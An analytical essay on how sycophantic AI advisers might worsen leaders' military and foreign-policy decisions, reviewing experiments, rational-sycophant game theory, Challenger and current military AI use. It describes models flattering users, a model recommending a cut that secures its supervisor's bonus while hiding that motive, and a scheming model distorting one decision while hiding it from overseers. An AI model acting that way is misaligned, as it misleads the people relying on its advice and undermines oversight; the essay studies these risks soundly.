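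These effects are large, but they come from a comparison with a chatbot that was instructed to politely treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. People who discussed their own quarrels rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right after the supportive chatbot and about 4.2 after the critical one. Flattery could account for all of that difference or none of it, because the experiment had no group showing how people would have rated themselves without talking to either chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as support.

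In the imagined disputes, the critical reply did at least match the majority's verdict. In the real ones, nobody knows who was at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

### What "49% more" means

The same work is the source of the widely repeated figure that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is a difference in percentage points, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as a model being 49 per cent more likely than a person to affirm the user. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 87% on average, a gap of 48 points, which made the models more than twice as likely to endorse it.

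The other two collections of questions confirm this reading. One contained only disputes in which Reddit had blamed the user, so the human rate was zero by design and a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. The models' rate there was 51%. In the other, made up of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, it was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which is probably where the headline number comes from.

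Both the 39% and the 87% leave out most of the answers, because the researchers counted only those that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done. That excluded about two thirds of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Rates for all answers can be calculated from the counts in the preprint of the same work. GPT-5 endorsed the user's action in 39% of all its answers, compared with 12% for humans and 11% for one small Mistral model, so some models were no more approving than people. The models differed from humans more consistently in how rarely they criticized the user than in how often they endorsed the action. Humans openly rejected the user's action in 19% of all answers, and no model did so in more than about 7%.

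### Political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied opinions that people already held. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, the first experiment had 1,083 Americans talk to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with a chatbot told to question them, and a third with a chatbot given no special instructions. The fourth group chatted about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

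The flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. The flattering chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is a different danger from confidence in a particular plan, because a minister who leaves a conversation thinking more highly of her own judgement may take that confidence into decisions she never discussed with the model.

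The results for standard chatbots are the most relevant to what current products do. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarizing these experiments, report that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes and that chatbots with special instructions shifted them only some of the time. The experiments on political opinions therefore don't contradict the thirty-task experiment as sharply as the title suggests. Standard chatbots did not make people more extreme in either, though a chatbot deliberately built to flatter could do so in politics.

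### Human advisers

One weakness of the Reddit baseline is that people on that forum enjoy telling strangers they are wrong. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used live human advisers instead. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

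The models were still much more agreeable than the human advisers, affirming the person's plan, openly or implicitly, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Outright challenges to the plan were rare from both the humans (3%) and the models (0%). Participants rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the humans. The AI also wrote more, at about 525 words per conversation compared with 65.

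Yet planned donations barely differed. They averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain the differences. Maier and colleagues point out that when the advisers did suggest an amount, the AI and the humans suggested almost the same one, about £36. When asked directly what it would do, the model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it suggested less, an amount close to what its users had in mind.

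This result is weaker evidence against an effect than it looks. If flattery pushed generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less, the two shifts would cancel out in the average. Comparing average donations would miss this, so Conlon and Schwardmann analysed people by their leaning. Each group also had only about 150 people, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the thirty-task experiment.

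The human advisers were also a poor substitute for a real staff. They were strangers with no expertise and nothing at stake, and more than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were human. A chief of staff who has watched three operations fail would presumably have more to say. No experiment here makes the comparison a general would most want to see, between a flattering model and experienced advisers.

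### Why the results differ

The results conflict mostly because the studies compare chatbots with different alternatives. Compared with using no AI, ordinary chatbots made people's choices more similar in one experiment and did not change political attitudes in another. The clear harms appear when a flattering chatbot is compared with one that criticizes or challenges the user. These findings are compatible because the effect of a flattering adviser can fall between that of no adviser and that of a critical one.

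The studies also differ in whether they measured choices or attitudes. People can move their rating of how right they were by a point without consequence, whereas a choice involving money may depend on other considerations. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar difference within one study. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that ranged from candid to extremely flattering. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinion, but users of the candid version were more likely than users of the ordinary version to end up less confident in their opinion.

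Confidence matters even when the choice stays the same. A commander who is 95% sure of her plan for a strike will spend less time on her deputy's objections than one who is 65% sure, and will be slower to call off the strike when a new report casts doubt on it.

Flattery may do more damage in personal conflicts than in problems where facts help. In a quarrel, the chatbot knows only what the user has told it, so it can't supply the other side's account. The supportive chatbot in the *Science* experiments prompted users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. A chatbot can offer much more useful information when the question is about a tax bill.

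But the thirty tasks don't clearly support this idea. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between objective and subjective tasks, between moral and non-moral ones, or between those that did and didn't involve predicting other people's behaviour. Whether people are defending themselves may matter more. Deciding how much to share with a stranger is a moral choice, but nobody has yet accused the participant of getting it wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann expect flattery to have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved.

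Some military decisions are problems that facts can help with, such as whether to strike a depot tonight. Others are much closer to a personal quarrel, such as whether last month's strike was a mistake and whether to change course because of it. In both cases, an adviser that rarely mentions the other side's point of view would leave out how the enemy is likely to respond.

### Whether people want flattery

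If leaders sought out the most flattering tool available, laboratory averages would understate the problem. Whether people prefer flattery depends, again, on what the flattering chatbot is compared with. People in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones, and saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in the *Science* experiments likewise preferred the supportive chatbot to the critical one.

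However, people don't seem to want more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though this difference could be due to chance. The choice was actually carried out for a small share of participants. They cared more about which model they were using, and picked the newer GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points.

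Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary version of an AI with one candid version and two flattering ones. Under repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the candid version gave accurate answers 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. People rated the candid version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences, but its result fits the others in suggesting that people dislike getting less agreement than they are used to and gain little from getting more.

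That would explain why developers haven't kept making models more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model offered more points for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less slanted than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and none was as slanted as the more sycophantic one. The slant has risen only slightly since 2024, which could be chance, and at that pace models would take about ten years to reach the more sycophantic chatbot's level. The survey covers only models available by spring 2026, and a single bad update can increase sycophancy faster than the trend, as one did with GPT-4o.

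The same preferences make the problem hard to fix. If a ministry replaced its ordinary assistant with a candid one, people would probably complain that the new one was rude and biased, including the ministers whose judgement it was meant to protect.

### How far this carries to leaders

Almost all of these participants were members of the public recruited online. An experiment in which executives forecast Nvidia's share price is an exception. Leaders differ from the public in several ways, some of which would make flattering advice more likely to change their decisions and others less likely.

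Leaders already know a great deal about their subject, so if flattering advice helps mainly by providing new information, it should help them less. In the rough estimate above, information pulled choices together by 0.39 standard deviations and flattery pushed them apart by about 0.17. If people learned half as much from the chatbot, the two effects would nearly cancel. If they learned a quarter as much, their choices would end up slightly further apart. This assumes that flattery works equally well on people who know the subject, which nobody has tested.

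In the thirty tasks, people who had at first misunderstood a problem moved 0.36 standard deviations closer together after chatting, compared with 0.19 for everyone else. This hints in the same direction, though the difference may also be chance. But an intelligence file may run to thousands of pages, while a lottery puzzle fits in a paragraph, so a model that has read the whole file could tell a general more than it could tell a volunteer about a lottery.

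Leaders also hold stronger commitments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings a minute earlier and could drop them without anyone knowing, but a prime minister who has promised on television to respond to an attack could not do so unnoticed. She might be hard to move in either direction, in which case flattery would change nothing because she was going to act anyway. Or she might use the AI's well-written points in favour to win over a doubtful cabinet. The advice would then change the decision without changing her mind, and none of these experiments would have detected that effect.

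The conversations were also short, lasting at most four minutes in the thirty-task experiment. It is reassuring that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than others did, but they too were having brief chats about unfamiliar problems. Their results are weak evidence about a commander who refines one plan with one assistant for three months. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine leading models and found that knowing more about the user made them more emotionally supportive, while the effect on their independence of judgement depended on the model's role. An assistant that knows a leader well may therefore be warmer with her without necessarily deferring to her more.

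Longer use may also affect whom people turn to for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal topics with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. People normally prefer advice from friends and family to advice from an AI. That preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one, mostly because people felt understood. Greater certainty did not explain the difference. The effect is small and concerns private life, but if a commander found her model easier to talk to than her deputy, she might see the deputy less, which would weaken the correction that premise 4 depends on.

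Finally, leaders can often choose their AI tools, and their staff can choose for them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not ask for AI help more often on tasks where it polarized them, and they asked for it less on moral and strategic problems. But they were only choosing whether to chat about a task, and had no reputation to protect. An aide who sets up a minister's AI assistant has a career to protect, and could add an instruction like the one given to the more sycophantic chatbot without anyone intending harm.

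### What an average can hide

The average effect can be favourable even if a few people are seriously harmed. In the thirty tasks, each group moved on average about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other. That could mean everybody moved a little, or that 80% of people moved 0.20 towards the middle while the other 20% moved 0.25 further out.

In Maier and colleagues' study, some people changed their planned donations by large amounts, but the average stayed about the same. After talking to the AI, one person cut their planned gift by £96 and another by £73, out of a possible £97. Three people made changes of more than £50 after talking to a human. Nobody can say whether the advice caused any of these changes.

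The experiments could not detect rarer harms. If one conversation in 1,000 led someone badly astray, the roughly 5,000 conversations with the baseline chatbot would include about five such cases, far too few to affect the result. None of them could have done much damage either, since a participant usually had a few dollars at stake. The experiments give some reason to expect that a government with a flattering adviser model would make slightly better decisions in most weeks of the year, but they can't show how the model would affect the one decision in a thousand that could start a war.

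## When a wrong endorsement becomes a catastrophe

A commander who orders a bad strike will often get away with it. The depot burns, the neighbouring country protests, and the staff move on to the next plan. Premise 5 depends on the few cases that end in catastrophe. In *Rational Sycophants and Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the game theorists Axelrod and Page explain why human advisers might support a risky plan even when they expect it to do harm. Most of the plan's possible outcomes must be good, so that the median is positive, but the rare bad ones must be so large that the average is negative. An adviser can then gain by backing the plan even if the leader punishes bad results as much as she rewards good ones.

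### A plan that works 95% of the time

Suppose a strike has a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit of whatever the commander's country values, and a 5% chance of starting a war that costs 100. Its average value is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05.

Suppose a leader is considering a strike that has a 95% chance of working. Her deputy gains 1 unit of credit if he backs a plan that works, and loses 1 if he backs one that fails. Supporting the strike therefore earns him 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average. If he objects and she goes ahead anyway, he will look wrong 95% of the time.

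The country's loss grows with the size of the disaster, but the deputy can lose only his job. To deter him from supporting the strike, the commander would have to punish failure more than 19 times as heavily as she rewards success. A fixed punishment that large would also make him oppose good plans. If the same strike risked a loss of only 10, it would be worth 0.45 on average, but he would still oppose it.

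Equal rewards and punishments don't always favour risk. A plan with a 40% chance of gaining 10 and a 60% chance of losing 1 is worth 3.4 on average, but the deputy would lose 0.20 on average by backing it. He has a reason to support plans that usually work and oppose those that usually fail.

### Why a good record proves little

Ten strikes like the first one would all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the commander would then see an adviser with a perfect record. A wise adviser might have backed ten plans with the same 95% chance of success, but where each failure would mean a loss of only 10. Because the chances of success are the same, the commander could not tell the two advisers apart from a run of successes, however long.

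Even an adviser who picks much safer plans is hard to identify. Suppose the wise adviser's plans fail only once in 1,000 times. If the commander starts out thinking an adviser is equally likely to be wise or reckless, ten successes raise the chance that he is wise to just 62%. She would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% sure, and few leaders order that many wars. She would learn more from a failure, but only after the damage was done. Axelrod and Page add that when losses have a long tail, meaning that extreme ones are rare but possible, she can learn little from a single result about how dangerous the plan was.

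Meanwhile, the reckless adviser's successes may win him influence. *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026), a university article about the research, reports the pair's view that leaders can't help rewarding advice that turned out well. Ordinary people make a similar mistake. In the experiment *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, players chose whether to cooperate to guard against random damage. They tended to stick with their previous choice when no damage occurred, and some who had cooperated stopped after damage did occur, so people didn't reliably learn to take precautions even from a disaster.

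### Twenty-four safe launches

The Space Shuttle shows how little a run of successes can prove. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle launch, in January 1986, and all seven people aboard died, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, recorded that before the accident, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000.

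The chance of 24 safe launches in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. Someone who gave the two estimates equal weight before the launches should therefore have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate afterward. Feynman compared relying on past safe launches to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn gives a player little reason to feel safe about the next.

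The fault was in the joints of the booster rockets, which rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights. Each flight that survived the erosion made the next one seem more acceptable, a pattern the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance" (summarized in McEntire, 2024, *Dysmemic Pressure*).

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from working. They persuaded the company's vice-president for engineering to recommend against flying. According to the Online Ethics Center, the vice-president then capitulated to pressure from NASA and Thiokol's own management, and reversed that recommendation during a teleconference.

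Lower-level managers failed to pass the warning on to the top decision-makers. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the top decision-makers didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have called off the launch if they had known all the facts.

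Axelrod and Page attribute the Challenger disaster partly to sycophantic advisers, and argue that supporting the launch may have been rational given the advisers' incentives. The evidence that advisers made this calculation is weaker than the evidence that their incentives were asymmetric. In Vaughan's account, people gradually lost sight of the risk, so nobody had to weigh a career against seven lives. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had played down the joint problem in its briefings to management, so even a perfectly candid model that had read only those briefings would have missed the danger. A model that had Thiokol's first recommendation could have raised it.

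### Older explanations of yes-men

Economists explained yes-men much earlier, without involving any catastrophe. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have an incentive to conform when a firm relies on a supervisor's subjective judgement of their work. The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. Suppose the commander needs to know how many civilians live near the depot. Her deputy can produce a good count with effort, but she has only a rough guess, and nobody will ever learn the true number. She can reward careful counting only by paying him more when his number is close to hers. He then gains by finding out her guess, even though she wants an accurate count.

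Preference training can create the same problem, because a rater who can't check an answer may score it by how well it fits what they already think. Users often tell the model their guess, whereas the deputy has to find out the commander's.

*Why Yes Men* notes that a boss in this position should keep her guess secret, yet real bosses with yes-men usually announce their opinions. One suggested reason is that bosses have bosses too, who think less of a manager whose staff disagree with her. A minister who wants an AI assessment to show the cabinet would have the same reason to tell the model what she thinks before asking.

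Yes-men aren't inevitable, even in theory. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000), a reply to Prendergast, argues that a well-designed contract can get an employee both to work hard and to report honestly. This result and the experiments on preference training both suggest that what gets rewarded matters more than whether there is a reward.

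The psychologist Irving Janis offered a different explanation in *Groupthink*, an essay first published in 1971. He argued that members of close groups under stress suppress their own doubts to preserve unity. By one insider's account, President Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow kept up the group's optimism in discussions of Vietnam through selective support, picking out the encouraging scraps from new reports. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, Robert Kennedy told the historian Arthur Schlesinger to stop objecting because the president had made up his mind.

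These stories are more convincing than the theory of groupthink. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) reports that one experiment tested 23 of the theory's predictions and supported only two, while seven results were significant in the opposite direction. Janis considered close-knit groups central to the problem, but some studies found more dissent in them. He also built the theory mostly from famous failures, where it is easy to find bad discussion in hindsight.

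One of Janis's remedies is that leaders should avoid stating their preference when they assign a question. This advice doesn't depend on his theory of groupthink, and the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, considers it the key factor. A general will find it hard to hide her opinion from people who have worked with her for years, but she can hide it from a model by wording one question carefully, provided that the system has no profile of her and the file doesn't already contain her view.

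### Which parts apply to AI

Axelrod and Page's rational sycophant is a person with a career, so applying the result to AI extends their argument. How well it applies depends on what the developers reward.

Most sycophancy in current models probably comes from training on immediate ratings, which people give before anyone knows how the advice turned out. In experiments on personal disputes, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies as higher in quality. A model trained on such ratings would tend to endorse the commander's strike whether its chance of success was 95% or 20%. It would support a wider range of bad plans than a rational sycophant would, but many of the extra plans would usually fail, and her staff would be more likely to recognise those as bad.

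A model trained on results could reproduce Axelrod and Page's finding much more closely. Suppose an army trains its adviser model on thousands of past operations and scores each recommendation +1 if the operation succeeded and −1 if it failed, regardless of how much was lost. Backing the 95% plan earns 0.90 on average, as it did for the deputy, so training favours the endorsement even if the model has no ambition and no understanding of the reward.

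This wouldn't strictly be sycophancy, because the model would recommend the strike to both the commander and the deputy who opposes it. The two-officer comparison would therefore show no shift toward the listener's view. An army could train its model not to flatter, confirm the improvement with that test, and still have an adviser that ignores rare disasters.

Scoring each result by its size would help, but only if the training data contained some disasters. Suppose a type of plan usually gains 1 but loses 10,000 once in every 1,000 times, for an average loss of about 9. There is a 61% chance that a set of 500 past cases would contain no failures, and the plan would then look like a certain gain.

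Models can also favour a leader's interests when she has expressed no opinion. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) repeatedly asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. The instructions said that the model reported to the chief executive in some trials and to the board or an outside auditor in others. Every trial included a document showing that the chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. Cutting the spending would raise income immediately, but at the expense of the future revenue it promised.

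Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget when projected income fell just short of the target, compared with when income was already above the target. When the same models reported to the auditor, the increase was 4.3%. Some of that response may be reasonable for a company about to miss a target, so the difference of 3.8 points is the better measure of favouritism. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). A follow-up with four models gave clearer results, where the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

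Three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and all eight are well behind the current flagships. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests, partly for how strongly they were likely to respond. Still, the experiment suggests that a leader may not have to reveal a preference if the file shows what she stands to gain. In one example, the model's reasoning included the conclusion that the cut would secure the bonus and a note that the bonus shouldn't drive the decision. Its explanation to the chief executive recommended the cut without mentioning the bonus.

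Axelrod and Page mainly suggest countering human sycophants by judging advisers on the depth and coherence of their advice instead of its results. This would work less well for AI, because a language model can write a deep and coherent case for almost any plan in seconds. Their other suggestion, a formal procedure that always includes the worst case, seems more useful, because a model that leaves the worst case out of a general assessment may still describe it well when asked.

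### What AI adds to a flattering staff

Leaders had flatterers long before AI, so the risk from AI depends on how it differs from them, and one difference is availability. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes asking Claude for a 2,000-word memo on the risks of attacking Iran, which Claude wrote in about four minutes. The request was neutral and the memo was frank, though the request came after the war had begun, and hindsight may have affected the prompt or the answer. A leader who asked for the case in favour of attacking could get it just as quickly, at any hour and as many times as she liked.

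The privacy of conversations with a model may matter more. When an aide flatters the commander in a meeting, the deputy hears it and can object. If the commander talks to a model alone the night before, she may arrive with her mind made up, and nobody else will know which arguments persuaded her or what they left out. The software may keep a record, but it can help prevent a mistaken strike only if someone reads it beforehand.

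Fluent writing makes weak arguments harder to spot. A nervous aide who agrees too quickly may sound unconvincing, but a model can support the same opinion with several well-organized paragraphs, the right military vocabulary and accurate references to the file.

The most important difference between a model and a human flatterer is probably that the model appears independent. A commander knows that her aide wants a promotion, and can allow for that. McEntire describes a standard economic result from Crawford and Sobel: as an adviser's interests diverge from a listener's, the listener gets less information from the advice, until she rationally ignores it. A known flatterer can therefore be fairly harmless. A model has no career to protect, so a leader may see no reason to discount its agreement, even though training has given it a similar bias toward agreeing.

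Having no career also gives a model an advantage over a human deputy. The deputy may stay silent because he fears dismissal, but a model doesn't become less candid tomorrow because the commander shouted at it today, unless the system stores the conversation.

### An illustrative estimate

Nobody has the data to calculate how many catastrophes sycophantic AI will cause, but invented numbers can show which quantities matter. Suppose leaders consult an AI adviser on 1,000 grave decisions.

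- In 200 of them, the leader's leaning is wrong.
- Candid advice from the model would correct 10 of those 200. The other 190 leaders would go ahead anyway, or the model wouldn't know enough to see the mistake.
- Flattery prevents 5 of the 10 corrections.
- One in 100 of these uncorrected errors leads to a catastrophe.

Flattery would cause an expected 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 extra catastrophes, or about a 1 in 20 chance of one. On the same assumptions, the 190 errors that even candid advice wouldn't fix would cause an expected 1.9 catastrophes, so flattery would add less than 3% to the total.

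Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Errors due to flattery | Expected extra catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 grave decisions | 50 | 0.5 |
| Candid advice would correct 40 errors per 1,000 decisions | 20 | 0.2 |
| Flattery prevents only 1 correction in 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 error in 10 is catastrophic | 5 | 0.5 |
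| 1 error in 1,000 is catastrophic | 5 | 0.005 |

Changing several assumptions at once can widen the range of estimates to a factor of 3,000. If candid advice would correct 40 errors, flattery prevents 30 of those corrections, and one error in 10 is catastrophic, the expected number of catastrophes is 3. If candid advice would correct only 4 errors, flattery prevents one of those corrections, and one error in 1,000 is catastrophic, the expected number is 0.001. Existing experiments don't rule out either estimate.

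The estimate also leaves out the 800 decisions in which the leader was right. A candid model will sometimes mistakenly talk a leader out of a good plan. If it would do so 4 times and flattery prevents 2 of those mistakes, flattery adds a net 3 errors instead of 5.

All of these figures compare flattering AI with candid AI. Compared with something else, flattering AI can reduce the number of wrong decisions instead of increasing it. In the original example, a leader with the flattering model still gets 5 of the 10 corrections, so she and the others carry out 195 wrong decisions. The next table also assumes that a flattering staff would correct 2 errors and a candid staff would correct 20.

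| What the flattering AI replaces | Wrong decisions without it | Wrong decisions with it | Change in expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candid AI | 190 | 195 | +0.05 |
| No advice | 200 | 195 | −0.05 |
| A flattering staff | 198 | 195 | −0.03 |
| A candid staff | 180 | 195 | +0.15 |

The thirty decision tasks of Conlon and Schwardmann provide some experimental support for the second row. The last row is the worst case in the table. It requires a leader who stops listening to people who were doing the job well, but it doesn't require a very sycophantic model.

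Fewer errors don't always mean fewer catastrophes, though. Suppose the flattering AI corrects five small factual mistakes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but encourages one reckless attack that has a 1 in 50 chance of causing one. The leaders would make four fewer errors, but the expected number of catastrophes would rise by 0.015.

### Whether the errors have to be aimed

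A scheming model could wait for the one decision where bad advice would do the most damage. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever each leader already leans toward, so its errors are spread across all the subjects leaders are wrong about, and most of them will be harmless. This is a good reason to think that sycophancy without a hidden goal is less dangerous than scheming.

With the illustrative numbers, the 5 errors due to flattery cause a total of 0.05 expected catastrophes. A schemer that distorted a single decision, chosen because a wrong answer had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, would cause 0.5 expected catastrophes, ten times as many.

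But scattered errors needn't be evenly spread. One catastrophe per 100 errors could mean that 20 of the 200 wrong leanings favour plans with a 10% chance of catastrophe, while the other 180 are harmless. If leaders are especially prone to misjudge dangerous plans, 60 of the leanings might favour such plans instead of 20. The average risk per error would then be 3%, and the extra catastrophes due to flattery would rise from 0.05 to 0.15. The model wouldn't have to select the dangerous cases, because the leaders' mistakes would already be concentrated there.

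Leaders learn to avoid plans that usually fail because they see them fail. But a bad plan that usually succeeds builds up a good record and can survive for years. The bad plans a leader still favors when she consults her adviser may therefore include an unusually large share with rare, enormous losses.

Overconfidence is another reason errors may cluster in risky decisions. Axelrod began studying sycophancy because national leaders so often overestimate their chances in such decisions. The World Economic Forum's *The curse of overconfidence* (2019) notes that historians blame hubris for Napoleon's march on Moscow, and that economists use it to explain why company takeovers often reduce the buyer's value. It also describes a model in which leaders persist with bad policies to protect their reputations, and overconfidence makes this worse. The historical examples are weak evidence of clustering,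 because people look for hubris after a disaster and seldom count the bold plans that worked. The takeover finding is better evidence because it covers successes as well as failures.

Inaction can be catastrophic too. Janis recounts that Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, joked when his intelligence chief reported losing radio contact with the Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel's group had convinced themselves that Japan wouldn't dare attack. A sycophantic model would have helped them justify doing nothing, just as it would help a more aggressive commander justify a strike.

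Clustering makes flattery more dangerous, but still less dangerous than a capable schemer. In the example, even when the risk per error triples, the scattered errors do less than a third as much harm as the single aimed one. They should also be easier to catch, because a model that merely agrees with its user would give the deputy the case against the strike as soon as he said he opposed it. A schemer would have a reason to hide its distortion from him.

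## Military and foreign-policy decisions

A model can reinforce a commander's mistaken leaning only if the commander or someone who briefs her consults it. American officers now have commercial models on both unclassified and classified networks. There is far less public evidence about what they ask these models, and nearly all of it concerns paperwork, planning and targeting. No published account shows a leader asking a model whether to fight at all.

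### What armed forces use models for

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools, opened with a government version of Google's Gemini. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke lists everyday uses that include analysing drone footage, drafting letters, and writing evaluations, memos and award citations, and flattery does little damage in the last of these.

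Burke's more relevant example is Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who told a conference that "Chat and I are really close lately". He said he used the chatbot for personal decisions and to predict supply shortages, and he encouraged subordinates to do the same. Burke thinks senior officers may be more exposed to flattery than junior ones. Early business research suggests that executives use AI more than their staff do. People also become less honest with an officer who rises in rank, and one Army War College study found senior Army leaders less willing than the general population to seek out opposing views. This evidence makes it more plausible that generals confide in chatbots, but it doesn't show that any of them has asked one whether to use force.

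On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. One stated purpose, quoted in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), is to "augment warfighter decision-making". That phrase could cover the decisions of a supply officer or a theatre commander.

Anthropic was not among the eight, although the armed forces had already used its models. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported in March 2026 that planners had used Anthropic's tools to prepare the raid into Venezuela on 3 January. Planners were still using the tools in US Central Command's region, the Middle East, while the Pentagon worked to replace them. Anthropic learned about the Venezuela planning only afterwards. One company official worried most that Anthropic had not validated the model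 for compiling target lists. If a developer can't see how an army uses its model, the public can't either, so the lack of reports about strategic use is only weak evidence that there is none.

Planning a raid is an operational task that begins after someone else has decided the raid may be worth doing. Strategy covers whether to do it and what will happen afterwards. The known uses of AI are operational, which is mostly reassuring, but operations and strategy are hard to separate because a plan that makes a raid look quick and low-risk also makes it easier to order.

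A model's output can also reach leaders through staff papers. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the officer adds that the general would like a show of force, the model's options may favour one. The general, who never used the model, would then read those options as the staff's own view.

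### Three warnings

A legal scholar in The Hague, the Chinese army's newspaper and a retired Indian naval officer have each warned about military AI that flatters commanders. They offer arguments but no measurements of how often this happens or whether it changes commanders' decisions.

Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute made the most careful of these arguments in *Global Policy* in 2025. He expects sycophancy to worsen officers' existing biases in the short term and to make the whole organization trust its AI too much in the long term.

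Suppose a commander is right in 45 of 50 decisions, and her AI model endorses every one. An audit would find that the model was right 90% of the time. But it was wrong in all five cases where she was wrong, which were the only cases in which she needed an adviser. An army impressed by the 90% figure might trust the model too much and drop a human reviewer who would have caught some of the five mistakes.

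Kwik proposes remedies in design, training and procedure. Developers can train a model on language that challenges wrong assumptions, and can penalize inaccurate agreement. The penalty again requires developers to know when the user is wrong.

Kwik considers user training necessary because design alone can never remove the problem completely. According to the Asser Institute's summary, this training involves making officers aware of the risk and teaching them to avoid wording that triggers agreement. Existing evidence favours the training on wording. Models agree less when users ask questions than when they make confident statements, while a warning banner did not reliably reduce a flattering chatbot's influence.

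Procedures are meant to limit the damage when a model flatters its user despite other safeguards. For instance, an army could have an officer who doesn't know the commander's view put the question to the model and file the answer before the commander sees it. This would take a few minutes and wouldn't depend on the model being candid with people who disagree with it.

In June 2026, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, called sycophantic AI a "severe threat" (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). It warned that models could validate choices commanders had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, and it named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk. Liu mentions no incident or test behind the warning, so the warning is better evidence of official concern than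 of actual harm.

Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that Beijing may no longer be able to keep that promise. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of it about nuclear weapons. Keeping a human in charge guards against a machine that acts alone, but not against flattery, which influences that human.

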